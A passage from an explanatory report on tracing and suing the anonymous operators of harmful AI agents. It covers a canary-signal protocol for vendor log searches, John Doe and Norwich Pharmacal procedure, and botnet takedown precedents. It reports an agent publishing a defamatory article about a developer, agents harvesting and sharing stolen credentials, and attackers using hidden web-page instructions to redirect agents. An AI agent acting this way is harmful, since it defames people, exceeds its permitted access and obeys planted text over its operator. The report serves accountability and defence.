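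Anthropic could read those transcripts freely because they came from its own tests and research. Customers would object on privacy grounds if a vendor went through their sessions in the same way. A lead from outside makes the search much smaller. If the Philadelphia police had known to ask, the wording and time of the tip would have narrowed the search to a few minutes of logs.

### A signal for the agent to read

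Chocron and colleagues propose to create such a lead on purpose. Somebody places a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in material that the agent will read. The agent software passes the material to the model, so the signal ends up in the vendor's log under a customer account. The protocol has four steps:

1. **Place the signal.** An authorised party, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, does this on the victim's behalf. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. If it doesn't, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next, such as the next employee on a list it is working through, and leave the signal there. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone either.
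2. **Note the time.** A message has a timestamp, and a file can trigger an alert when the agent opens it. The authority adds a margin before and after to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. **Ask the vendors.** The authority sends the signal and the time window to each participating vendor. The vendor checks that the requester is authorised, records the request for later audit and doesn't tell the operator.
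4. **Search the logs.** The vendor scores every session that was active in the window and ranks those that match. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or pass the candidates to the authority for further investigation. The authority doesn't see the contents of unrelated sessions.

GitHub could have tried this in the MJ Rathbun case. The agent kept reading and answering comments for days while Shambaugh was looking for its operator. GitHub's abuse team could have posted a comment with a random reference code, waited for a reply, and asked vendors to search for the code in the minutes before the reply. Shambaugh could have posted the comment himself, but under the protocol a vendor would not accept a search request from a private individual.

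Sometimes the agent has stopped before anyone can place a signal. Text it has already read may then serve instead, because *Who Owns This Agent?* counts as a signal any long stretch of text in the agent's input that is unique within the time window. Shambaugh's original comment closing the code request might have qualified. The protocol assumes logs that also contain the model's replies, so a vendor could search them for a sentence from the agent's article, although Chocron and colleagues did not test this. The search would have to be limited to logs from before the article was published, because other people may later have pasted it into the same model to discuss it.

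### Exact strings and recognisable properties

A lexical signal is an exact string of characters, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19, that the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. If the last six characters are random letters and digits, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities. Among 50,000 sessions, the expected number of coincidental matches is about 0.00002, so a match is almost certainly genuine.

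But the string has to reach the model intact. Agent software often shortens long conversations, strips web pages down to their main text or transcribes speech, and any of these can remove or alter the string. A semantic signal is meant to survive such changes because it is a property of the content, such as the caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the purpose of a web page. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a small model that estimates whether the property is present.

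Many innocent sessions contain an angry caller, so a single property like this cannot identify anyone. Chocron and colleagues therefore use a combination of properties. The authority lists *n* ordinary properties, secretly picks *k* of them at random and works all *k* into the material. Under this m-of-k rule, the vendor reports a match if it detects at least *m* of those *k* in a session. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, for example, the vendor can miss two properties and still find the session.

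The secret choice makes coincidental matches less likely, because other properties that happen to occur in a session don't count. A list of 30 properties contains 142,506 different sets of five. Raising *m* makes false matches rarer but makes the right session easier to miss. Raising *k* allows more properties to be missed.

### Three tests

Chocron and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of agent work. None of the tests used a real vendor's customer logs.

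- **Conversation.** A small open-weight model generated 200,000 conversations of twelve turns each, on everyday topics. The researchers used a list of 30 writing patterns and had a model rewrite one of the human's messages for each pattern they had picked.
- **Web.** They marked pages from a sample of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as if an agent were collecting information from them. About 200,000 other pages served as the unmarked comparison.
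- **Cyber.** An agent tried to solve fifteen purpose-built hacking exercises by finding a hidden code in each. The researchers marked the web pages that it had to read, and measured false matches on 150 unmarked sessions.

Lexical signals worked almost perfectly with operators who weren't trying to avoid detection. The search recovered every reference code placed in a conversation and every random identifier in the cyber exercises. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the string to the model. When another language model first extracted the page's content, the visible strings with reported results still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

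Semantic signals also had high recovery rates but produced many more false matches. The table gives results for five properties. Its last column applies each false-match rate to a hypothetical window with 50,000 active sessions.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False matches among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 5,300 |
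| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 750 |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 1,800 |

A vendor can reduce false matches by requiring more properties for a match. Requiring all five properties on the web pages cut the false-match rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but recovery also fell from 96.9% to 86.3%. In conversations, placing nine properties and requiring six gave 79.0% recovery with 0.20% false matches. Determined operators can lower the recovery rate, but this makes their agent less useful.

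The recovery figures for web and cyber may be too high. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and the researchers did not compare examples of equal length. The cyber false-match rate is also imprecise, since one session out of 150 changes it by 0.7 percentage points. The conversation results come from a much larger sample, but one model wrote all the conversations, and real customers' sessions are more varied.

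### How many matches are wrong

Most matches from the stricter conversation setting would be wrong, even though its false-match rate is only 0.20%. Suppose 50,000 sessions were active in the time window and one of them belongs to the agent. The setting would produce about 100 false matches and have a 79% chance of matching the right session. On average, any given match would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one (0.79 ÷ 100.79).

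The authority can repeat the test with a new secret choice of properties and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the expected number of false matches falls to 100 × 0.002, or 0.2. The probability that the right session matches both times is 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%. A session that matches both times is the right one about 76% of the time (0.62 ÷ 0.82).

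The errors probably aren't independent. A long session that covers many subjects contains many of the listed properties by chance, so it is more likely than average to match both times. The cyber tests provide evidence of this clustering. At one setting, unmarked sessions triggered an average of 6.3 of the 28 property detectors, or 22.5%. If the detectors erred independently, an unmarked session would match at least five of seven chosen properties about 0.8% of the time. The measured rate was 3.8%, nearly five times as high.

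Clustering can make the second test much less useful. If a session that falsely matched the first time has a 10% chance of matching again, ten false matches remain instead of 0.2, and a remaining match has only about a 6% chance of being correct. A second test would help more if it used a different type of signal. For example, an authority could follow a semantic match with a random code, because sessions that confuse a classifier are no more likely than others to contain that code.

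All these figures assume that the agent uses the vendor doing the search. If it uses another vendor's model, every match is false. If there is a 50% chance that it uses the searching vendor, a session that passes two independent tests belongs to the agent about 61% of the time, not 76%.

A list of 100 candidates is still useful as a lead. The vendor can open the sessions and look for the victim's name, the threatening message or the commands from the break-in, and can often rule out the wrong ones quickly. But its staff then read the private work of up to 100 customers who did nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues advise vendors to choose the threshold according to the consequences of a false match, and to put matches through their abuse-response or legal process before acting. Naming an innocent customer to a plaintiff is much harder to undo than suspending an account by mistake.

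Investigators can find the right session and still not know who was at fault. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that redirect another operator's agent, and the log leads to that operator's account even though the operator was also deceived. The session would at least contain the page with the planted instructions, which could be the operator's best defence.

### Where the search fails

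The method doesn't cover self-hosted agents. Chocron and colleagues justify this restriction by saying that vendors offer the most convenient access to the most capable models, but convenience is now a stronger reason than capability. The method does cover open-weight models that run on a commercial provider's servers, since the provider can log requests just as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

The search takes longer, but is still possible, when an operator uses several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to. A signal reaches only the vendor whose model processed that message, so the authority would have to send the request to all the likely vendors. Each would return its own false matches, and a vendor outside the scheme would return nothing. If the operator bought access through a reseller, the vendor's log may show only the reseller's account, and the authority would have to ask the reseller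 to continue the search.

The vendor must still have the log when the request arrives. *Who Owns This Agent?* assumes only that vendors keep records for a limited time, and a victim may take months to discover the harm. The Philadelphia police heard about the tip after 81 days, about seven weeks after a vendor with a 30-day retention period would have deleted the record. For a victim, an early request to preserve the relevant logs may therefore matter more than a fast answer.

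A vendor may also refuse to search. The protocol assumes an honest vendor with a working relationship with the authority, and no vendor is known to have adopted it. A search takes staff time, risks exposing private data and may produce evidence against the vendor. Courts can order some vendors to hand over records, but a vendor in another country may be outside their jurisdiction. The amount of work is a weaker reason to refuse, because it depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In a test of exact-string search on up to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions.

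Stolen accounts are harder to deal with, because the records identify the account's owner instead of the person who misused it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and shared them with other agents. Anyone relying only on Hugging Face's account records would have suspected those users. The same can happen with a model vendor's API key, which people sometimes publish by accident in their code. The payment details then belong to the key's owner, who is also a victim. The vendor may still have the network address from which the requests came, and a sudden change in a customer's usage can suggest theft.

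### Activity patterns and writing style

Activity patterns can support a match without a planted signal. Suppose an agent publishes ten posts over several days, and a vendor looks for accounts that sent a request in the minute before each one. If an account's activity in each minute is independent, an account active in 5% of all minutes would match all ten posts by chance about once in ten trillion times. An account active in 90% of minutes would match 35% of the time. The method works well for agents that run occasionally and badly for those that run around the clock, as MJ Rathbun did for 59 hours.

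Writing style is a poor guide to an agent's operator because the model writes most of the text. At best, the style of an article can suggest which model produced it, and Chocron and colleagues point out that thousands of customers may share the same model. Knowing the likely model can still save time in deciding which vendor to ask first. Operators reveal more in what they write themselves: instructions, configuration files, old posts under the same username, and messages to the victim.

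Before language models, researchers had shown that writing style could help narrow down who wrote a text. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues identified the right author out of 100,000 candidates in more than 20% of cases. Their software compared features such as word choice and punctuation, and needed a collection of each candidate's known writing.

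Language models can also link accounts using what people say about themselves. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models extract identifying details from pseudonymous posts, search for profiles with similar details, and reason about whether the best candidates were the same person. One test linked accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Others matched Reddit users across film communities, or matched the earlier and later halves of one user's history. At best, the system found 68% of the true matches (recall), and 90% of the matches it reported were correct (precision). The best method without language models found almost none of the true matches at that precision.

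These results suggest a threat to the anonymity of an operator who has posted for years under a pseudonym and uses it for an agent too. They are weaker evidence that someone could identify an operator who leaves only a short message and a configuration file, because the systems in the tests had much more text to work with. The error rate is also a serious problem for a victim who wants to accuse someone. At 90% precision, one in ten of the people named is innocent and may struggle to prove that they never ran the agent.

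## Court procedures for naming and suing an unknown operator

A vendor or platform that knows who runs an agent has no general duty to tell the victim. A court can compel it to, but only after someone starts a case. In the United States, a victim can file a John Doe suit, which is a lawsuit against a defendant whose name the victim doesn't yet know. The victim then uses the court's power to get identifying information from the companies that each hold some of it.

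### From letter to subpoena

The victim's lawyer usually begins with a preservation letter, asking each company to keep its records of the account. If the government makes the request, a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2703(f), requires the provider to keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) warns that it might not keep records without such a request. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* offer 90 days' preservation only to US law enforcement in criminal investigations. A company outside the lawsuit can usually ignore a private letter, but sending one costs little. Once the lawsuit is filed, the claimant can ask the judge to order preservation.

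The complaint names "John Doe 1" and describes the defendant by an online account, such as the person who controls crabby-rathbun on GitHub. Defamation is a matter of state law, and federal courts generally hear state-law claims only between citizens of different states. A claimant can't prove the citizenship of an unknown defendant, so a state court is the safer choice for a defamation claim. The victim of a computer break-in can sue in federal court under the federal hacking law.

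Federal Rule 26(d) stops both sides from gathering evidence, even from outsiders, until they have met to plan the case. A claimant cannot meet with an unknown defendant, so the claimant asks the judge for permission to take early discovery. Many judges follow *Columbia Insurance v. Seescandy.com*, a 1999 California federal court decision. Under that decision, the claimant must describe the defendant precisely enough to show that a real person or entity exists, list its attempts to find them, show that the claim could survive a motion to dismiss, and explain which records are likely to supply the name.

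The claimant must show that the defendant is a real person, which takes some extra work when the account belongs to an agent. The agent's own statements about its operator prove nothing, but the claimant can argue that somebody must have installed the software, obtained a machine and arranged access to a model. If the judge is satisfied, the claimant can send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony.

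### What each company can disclose

The claimant normally has to send the subpoenas in sequence, because each answer says whom to ask next.

| Record holder | What a civil subpoena can produce | What breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Name, email address, billing details, network addresses | A false name, a throwaway email address, a free account |
| Email provider | Recovery address or phone number, log-in addresses | A provider abroad, or one that keeps few records |
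| Network provider or host | The customer who had the network address at that moment | A VPN, a shared connection, deleted records |
| Model vendor | The customer's name, email address and payment details | No way to find the account, or no vendor at all |
| Payment firm | The cardholder or account holder | A prepaid or stolen card |

GitHub will give a civil claimant the network address used to register the account and the address in use at a specified time or event, such as when the agent published its article. The full log-in history requires a criminal court order or a search warrant, and private repositories require a warrant, which a private claimant can't get. GitHub notifies the user first and asks for at least two weeks. It doesn't charge for the first five accounts, so legal fees are the main expense.

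The network address may belong to a home internet connection, a rented machine or a VPN, which relays traffic and shows its own address instead of the user's. Home connections are the most useful for identifying the operator. Before naming a subscriber, a cable company needs a court order and must notify the subscriber.

Identifying an operator through a model vendor is harder. Under its April 2026 rules for civil requests, OpenAI accepts subpoenas from two California courts, and accepts out-of-state subpoenas only after a California court has reissued them (OpenAI, 2026). A request should contain enough information to find the account, such as an email address. OpenAI says it may be unable to find an account from a name, network address, physical address or phone number alone. The claimant therefore needs the right email address before making the request, and the platform's records will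 contain it only if the operator used the same address for the platform and OpenAI accounts.

OpenAI's civil rules don't offer a search for the agent's own words either.

### Orders to AI companies for user data

US investigators have already used a warrant to try to identify a ChatGPT user from the text of his chats. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2025) describes what the journalist Thomas Brewster called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. The administrator of several child-abuse websites had quoted some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies to an undercover agent, and the government asked OpenAI whose account they came from. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls this a reverse search, because investigators start with the prompts and look for the user. The authorities later arrested a suspect, though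 the arrest alone doesn't show that OpenAI's records identified him. Stanford CIS (2026) describes a separate case in which the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok, but already knew whose account it wanted.

Such requests are still rare. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received 20 government demands for account information, covering 55 accounts, and provided data in response to seven. It received two demands for prompts or replies and complied with both. These figures don't include requests from civil claimants.

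In private litigation, courts have been more willing to order disclosure of conversations than of names. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs for their copyright case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). The newspapers wanted to see what ChatGPT produced and did not need to identify its users.

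Music publishers suing Anthropic asked for the names of people who had used Claude to obtain song lyrics, but a federal judge refused in August 2025. Eslinger (2025), in *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case*, reports that the judge was not persuaded that the case required users' personal information. A claimant suing a John Doe defendant has a better argument, because the case can't go on without the defendant's name. But none of the civil orders discussed here gave a private claimant the identity of an unknown user.

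A court can also order a vendor to block an account. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for three weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The woman who sued knew who the alleged stalker was, but the same kind of order could stop an agent with an unknown operator if someone could tell the vendor which account to block.

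State attorneys general have much wider powers than private victims. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demanded that OpenAI identify every employee, officer and agent involved, and every account, credential and computer system. It also told OpenAI not to destroy relevant documents. The attorney general issued it in a consumer-protection investigation, without first filing a lawsuit or asking a judge for early discovery.

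### Tests that protect anonymous speakers

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so American judges don't grant an unmasking order just because a claimant feels insulted. An unmasking order makes a third party disclose who is behind an account. In *Dendrite v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted the names of people who had criticised it on an internet message board. A New Jersey appeals court refused. Public Citizen's *Appeals Court Protects Anonymous Internet Critics of New Jersey Company* (2001), a press release from an advocacy group that argued for the critics, says that no US appeals court had considered the question before. The court required the claimant to:

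1. try to notify the anonymous speaker, including by a post on the same message board, and allow time for an objection;
2. set out the exact statements complained of;
3. produce evidence for each element of the claim.

The judge then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Delaware's highest court simplified the test four years later in *John Doe No. 1 v. Cahill* (2005). An anonymous commenter on a local blog had called town councilman Patrick Cahill paranoid and written of his "obvious mental deterioration." Cahill got the commenter's network address from the blog's owner and then obtained an order requiring Comcast to name the subscriber. The trial judge had asked only whether Cahill was suing in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the order because some people sue mainly to expose or silence a critic, and a good-faith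 test would let them succeed with a weak claim. A claimant must instead produce enough evidence to defeat a motion for summary judgment, which a court grants when there is no real factual dispute to try. The court kept the notice requirement but dropped the separate balancing step, reasoning that the evidence test already balances the competing interests.

Cahill lost because the court regarded the comments as opinion. The court observed that people use blogs and chat rooms mostly to express views, and that readers don't expect them to be as reliable as a newspaper.

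Which test applies depends partly on where the claimant sues. California, where GitHub and several large model vendors are based, follows *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), which also requires evidence for the claim but omits the balancing step. Judges demand less when the complaint concerns a break-in or fraud, since neither is protected speech.

### When an agent chose the words

No court is known to have applied these tests to an agent's article. A claimant could argue that the operator has nothing to protect, because the tests exist so that people aren't frightened out of expressing their views, and an operator who says that nobody chose the words disclaims any view. Ayres and Balkin's point about libel law, that a program can't be frightened into silence, applies here too.

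The operator could reply that people have a right to publish material they didn't write, and that running an opinionated agent is a form of speech. Somebody chose to give the agent MJ Rathbun a blog and a configuration file with an instruction to have strong opinions. The operator could also argue that people would stop running agents that criticize others if courts unmasked the owners of such agents on request.

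The judge has to decide before anyone has checked the operator's story. Even Shambaugh couldn't rule out that a person had written or directed the article. Courts will therefore probably apply the ordinary test to any text that a human might have written. The operator can object as "John Doe" through a lawyer, but claiming the article as protected speech makes it harder to deny responsibility for it later.

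The evidence test can work in agent cases because claimants need evidence only on matters within their control. The Delaware court did not require Cahill to prove actual malice before learning the defendant's identity. By the same reasoning, a victim should not have to show that an operator supervised an agent carelessly before learning who the operator is, when the proof is on the operator's machine.

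The notice requirement is harder to apply. A message on the agent's comment thread technically satisfies the *Dendrite* rule, but the agent may read it and reply without the operator ever seeing it. To give the operator a chance to object, a judge should also require notice to the email address in the platform's records.

### Why the account holder may be the wrong defendant

A network provider identifies whoever pays for the connection, but that person may not be running the agent. The makers of the film *The Cobbler* faced this problem after they traced an illegal download to a network address and sued its unknown user. DWW's *US Court of Appeals Rules Copyright Owners Need More Than an IP* explains that the subscriber was Thomas Gonzales, but residents and visitors of an adult care home could use the connection. The Ninth Circuit held that the subscription alone did not support a reasonable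 inference that Gonzales had downloaded the film, and that he was not liable merely for failing to police his connection, according to Justia's summary, *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018). Bloomberg Law's *Adam Sandler Movie Entity Owes Legal Fees for Copyright Claim* (2018) reports that the film company had to pay $17,000 of his legal fees.

The same reasoning protects a parent whose teenager runs an agent at home and a developer whose API key was stolen. It doesn't protect someone who starts an agent and then ignores it, because that person did more than leave a connection open. To show that a subscriber is the operator, a claimant needs further evidence, such as payments to a model vendor or log-ins that match the agent's posts. The claimant is safer questioning the subscriber as a witness before naming them as the defendant.

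### Limitation periods and deleted logs

A defamation claimant in California has one year to sue, normally counted from first publication. Filing a John Doe complaint can stop that period from running. If the claimant truly didn't know the defendant's name, they can add it later and have up to three years from filing to serve the defendant.

Federal courts can be stricter. Rule 15(c) allows a claimant to replace one defendant with another after the limitation period ends if there was a mistake about identity, but most federal appeals courts hold that not knowing the defendant's name doesn't count as a mistake. A more generous state rule may save the claim. If none applies, the claimant has to identify the operator before the period ends.

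Network providers and model vendors may delete logs well before the deadline to sue. The newspapers' lawsuit was an unusual exception, in which the court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A victim who waits eleven months to sue in California is still in time, but by then nobody may be able to identify the defendant.

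### The English route

English law lets a victim seek an unknown wrongdoer's name before suing anyone. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974), a company knew that importers were infringing its patent but didn't know who they were. The House of Lords made the customs authorities disclose the names, which they had from the import paperwork. Anyone who becomes mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to identify the wrongdoer to the victim. This clearly covers a platform that hosts a libel, and probably also a vendor whose model wrote it. The claimant normally pays the disclosing party's costs.

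A claimant can also sue "persons unknown", but only if the description allows the court to reach the defendant. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Ltd* (2019), a driver had injured Bianca Cameron and fled. She had the car's registration number and wanted to sue "the person unknown driving" it, so that the car's insurer would have to pay the judgment. The UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to allow this, although a fund run by motor insurers could still compensate her.

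Lord Sumption, who wrote the judgment, distinguished people who are anonymous but identifiable from people whom nobody can identify. Squatters are identifiable because a claimant can pin the papers to the door of the house they occupy. A description of a past act, such as driving a particular car on a particular day, doesn't identify anyone. As he wrote, "It cannot be enough that the wrongdoer himself knows who he is." People have a right to be heard before a court rules against them, so the claimant must serve the papers (formally deliver them) in a way that can reasonably be expected to bring the case to their attention.

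English courts had already allowed service by email on the anonymous publishers of defamatory websites, and Lord Sumption approved of this. An operator who checks the agent's account would probably count as identifiable too, because a message there should reach them. An operator who has abandoned the agent is closer to the driver in Cameron, because the papers would reach only the agent, which might reply without any person knowing about the case.

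A court can dispense with service on someone who hides to evade it, but only if that person knows that a case has begun or is likely. An agent's reply to a legal notice doesn't prove that its operator knows this. Evidence that the operator had read press coverage of the dispute would be more useful.

### Evidence in another country

Foreign victims often need records from American companies. Under 28 U.S.C. 1782, a US federal court can order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need only be within reasonable contemplation, so the applicant doesn't have to sue first. An English victim could use this statute to ask a federal court in California for GitHub's records. The judge has discretion to refuse, and the user whose records are sought can object.

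An American victim who needs records from abroad has a slower route, usually a formal request from one court to another. This difficulty can arise even with an American vendor such as OpenAI, which requires claimants to serve its Irish company, under Irish law, for data about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. A claimant who doesn't know who the operator is doesn't know where the operator lives either, and may learn only from OpenAI's reply that they served the wrong company.

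Winning abroad may also achieve little. Under a 2010 federal law, American courts enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. A claimant with an English judgment against an operator in Ohio might therefore be able to collect only from the operator's assets in England.

### What the Ooki DAO judgment was worth

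The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, won a case against Ooki DAO, which had no address and never came to court. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group whose members govern a piece of software by voting with digital tokens. The CFTC sued it in September 2022 for running an unregistered trading platform, and delivered the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and a notice on its online forum. The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022) reports that Judge William Orrick treated this as valid service.

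Several outside groups objected that the CFTC could not sue Ooki DAO because it was a technology. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, Judge Orrick held in December 2022 that the token holders controlled the software and that the CFTC could sue them collectively as an unincorporated association. He had also ordered the CFTC to serve the founders of the earlier company behind the software, who were known token holders. Ooki DAO missed its January 2023 deadline to appear. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggested that nobody appeared because anyone who defended the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability.

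On 8 June 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave a default judgment for $643,542 against Ooki DAO. The platform was still operating, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. The court also ordered American web hosts and domain registrars that received notice of the judgment to take down the offending pages and preserve related documents (*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, 2023). In a separate administrative order, the CFTC (2023) had found the founders liable for Ooki DAO's debts from its violations.

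The judgment's value depended on known founders who could be made to pay and known hosts who could be made to act. An agent with a lone anonymous operator has no founders on record and isn't an association of any kind. Service through the agent's account might still work if the court believed a person would read the message.

A default judgment against "John Doe" would do little for a private victim. Many American judges would refuse to grant one, and a bank cannot freeze a customer's account without knowing the customer's name. The victim also could not easily use the judgment to remove a defamatory article. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment over a bad review, but the California Supreme Court held that she could not use it to make the review site Yelp delete the text. Federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. GitHub could still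 take an article down voluntarily, and might do so if shown a judgment. Victims of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have had more success, because courts let them seize the infrastructure.

A default judgment against a named operator is much more useful. In California it lasts ten years, and the creditor can renew it.

### A defamation claim against an agent's operator

Suppose an agent like MJ Rathbun publishes an article about a California resident, and the resident sues in a California state court. The weeks and hours below are illustrative estimates that assume nobody objects and every record exists.

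| Step | Order needed | Weeks | Lawyer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send preservation letters | None | 1 | 3 |
| File a complaint against John Doe 1 | None | 2 | 15 |
| Ask for early discovery | Leave from the judge | 4 | 12 |
| Get the email and network addresses from GitHub | Subpoena | 4 | 6 |
| Trace them through the email and network providers | Subpoenas, and a court order for a cable company | 6 | 10 |
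| Get the customer's details from the model vendor | Subpoena that names the account | 6 | 8 |
| Add the operator's name and serve the papers | None | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **26** | **60** |

At $400 an hour, the search costs $24,000 and takes six months. An objection can more than double both the cost and the time. In Cahill's case, nine months passed between the commenter's motion to block disclosure and the final decision. If a similar dispute took 80 hours, it would add $32,000. Even without an objection, the search costs twice the $12,000 that the claim in the earlier hypothetical was worth to the victim.

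An objection might also succeed. A court would probably treat MJ Rathbun's accusations of prejudice and insecurity as opinion, as a Delaware court did with "paranoid". A claimant should rely on invented details that the article presented as fact, and swear that they are false. California also lets defendants ask the court early on to throw out weak lawsuits over public speech. Filing that motion normally pauses discovery, and a claimant who loses it pays the defendant's legal fees.

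In situation (a), where a hidden operator uses a vendor's model, the claim often fails when the claimant tries to get the operator's identity from the vendor. GitHub can supply an email address, but the operator may have created it only for the agent, as MJ Rathbun's operator said they had done with its accounts. If the vendor account uses a different address, the claimant has nothing that OpenAI would accept under its civil rules. The network address may still lead to a home connection or a rented machine, and any message from the operator to the victim adds another address to trace. An operator who consistently used a VPN that keeps no records would probably stay hidden.

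In situation (b), where the operator runs the model on their own machines, there is no vendor to ask. This saves six weeks and $3,200, but the claim then depends on the network address, and the search fails if the operator used a VPN. If the address leads to a home, the claimant gets the subscriber's name but not proof that the subscriber ran the agent, the same problem that defeated the makers of *The Cobbler*. A household member who had a powerful computer with an agent program on it would be a strong suspect, but that person may have wiped the disk after receiving the network provider's notice.

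In situation (c), where the operator has abandoned the agent, nobody is likely to object. The main danger is that records needed to identify the operator have been deleted because of their age. GitHub may still have the network address used to open the account after the network provider has deleted its record of who was using that address. If the records survive, the claimant can serve the operator at home like any other defendant and argue that leaving an agent running unattended was careless. If they don't, the claimant can reach only the agent, and the case ends without a defendant.

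## What lawsuits against anonymous botnet operators achieved

A lawsuit can stop a harm even if nobody ever learns the defendant's name, as companies have shown since 2010 by suing botnet operators. A botnet is a network of computers, televisions or other devices that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely. The operator can order thousands of devices to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic, usually without the devices' owners noticing.

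The victim of a botnet is in much the same position as the victim of an AI agent with an anonymous operator. The attack comes from machines whose owners did not knowingly take part, and the person directing it is hidden. But infected machines usually have to contact a server for instructions, and a court can take the server or its address away from the operator.

### The Waledac method

In February 2010, Microsoft used a tactic that nobody had reportedly tried against a global malware attack before, according to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*. Its target was Waledac, a botnet of tens of thousands of computers that sent spam. The case went through five steps:

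1. Microsoft sued "John Does 1–27" in a federal court in Virginia, the home state of the company that runs the master list of .com addresses. The complaint was under seal, as Fox News' *Microsoft to deactivate botnet army* reported, so the defendants couldn't read it.
2. Microsoft asked for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning without hearing the other side. Defendants normally have a right to notice, but a botnet's operators could use the warning to move it and destroy evidence, as a presentation published by the domain-name authority explains (ICANN's *DNS Abuse*). A federal judge can grant a secret order if the claimant shows immediate and irreparable harm. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once.
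3. On 22 February, the judge ordered 277 domain names cut off. The infected computers used those names to find the servers that sent their commands. Cranton, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote that the order had severed the connection to most of them.
4. Microsoft notified the defendants by email and by publishing the court papers on a website.
5. Nobody answered, so Microsoft asked for a default judgment. It obtained one in October 2010, along with permanent possession of the domains.

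The defendants knew about the case. According to Silicon UK, Microsoft gave the court evidence that they had tried to knock its law firm's website offline and had threatened a researcher. This evidence helped to show that the notice had worked.

Six months after the order, Microsoft said that communications within the botnet were still down. Losing the domains stopped the malware from receiving commands but didn't remove it from the infected computers. eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* reports 58,000 infected network addresses at the end of August 2010, down from 64,000 in late July.

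The lawsuit never named an operator. In 2017, seven years after Microsoft took the domains, a criminal investigation led Spanish police to arrest Peter Levashov, a Russian. He pleaded guilty the next year to US charges over a later botnet, and the US Justice Department said he had also run Waledac.

Microsoft still uses the method. It filed a sealed complaint against two linked malware operations on 10 June 2026 and obtained a secret order the next day, according to the court papers on Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026). The judge also allowed early discovery and electronic service. Microsoft published its notice to the five unnamed defendants on 24 June. On 7 July, 27 days after the complaint, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which keeps the restrictions in place while the case continues. In the six-month search for a defamatory agent's operator estimated earlier, the plaintiff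 would still have been waiting for GitHub's records after 27 days.

### Rustock and the volume of spam

Waledac could send about 1.5 billion messages a day, a small part of the world's spam. Rustock sent 47.5% of all spam at its height in 2010, according to an estimate by the security company Symantec quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft details Rustock botnet takedown*. Its infected computers contacted fixed network addresses instead of domain names, so Microsoft needed to seize the machines at those addresses. In March 2011, after Microsoft filed another John Doe suit, US Marshals seized servers from five hosting companies in seven locations.

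Symantec's first measurements of the effect were hard to interpret. Spam fell by 12% in a day (Nisbet, 2011), but it had fallen by a similar amount in December, when Rustock was inactive for several days and then returned as strong as before.

After a week, the drop was much larger. eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports a fall from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion, or 37%. Spam for March as a whole fell by only about 2%, partly because half the month came before the seizure, but also because other botnets had begun to replace Rustock.

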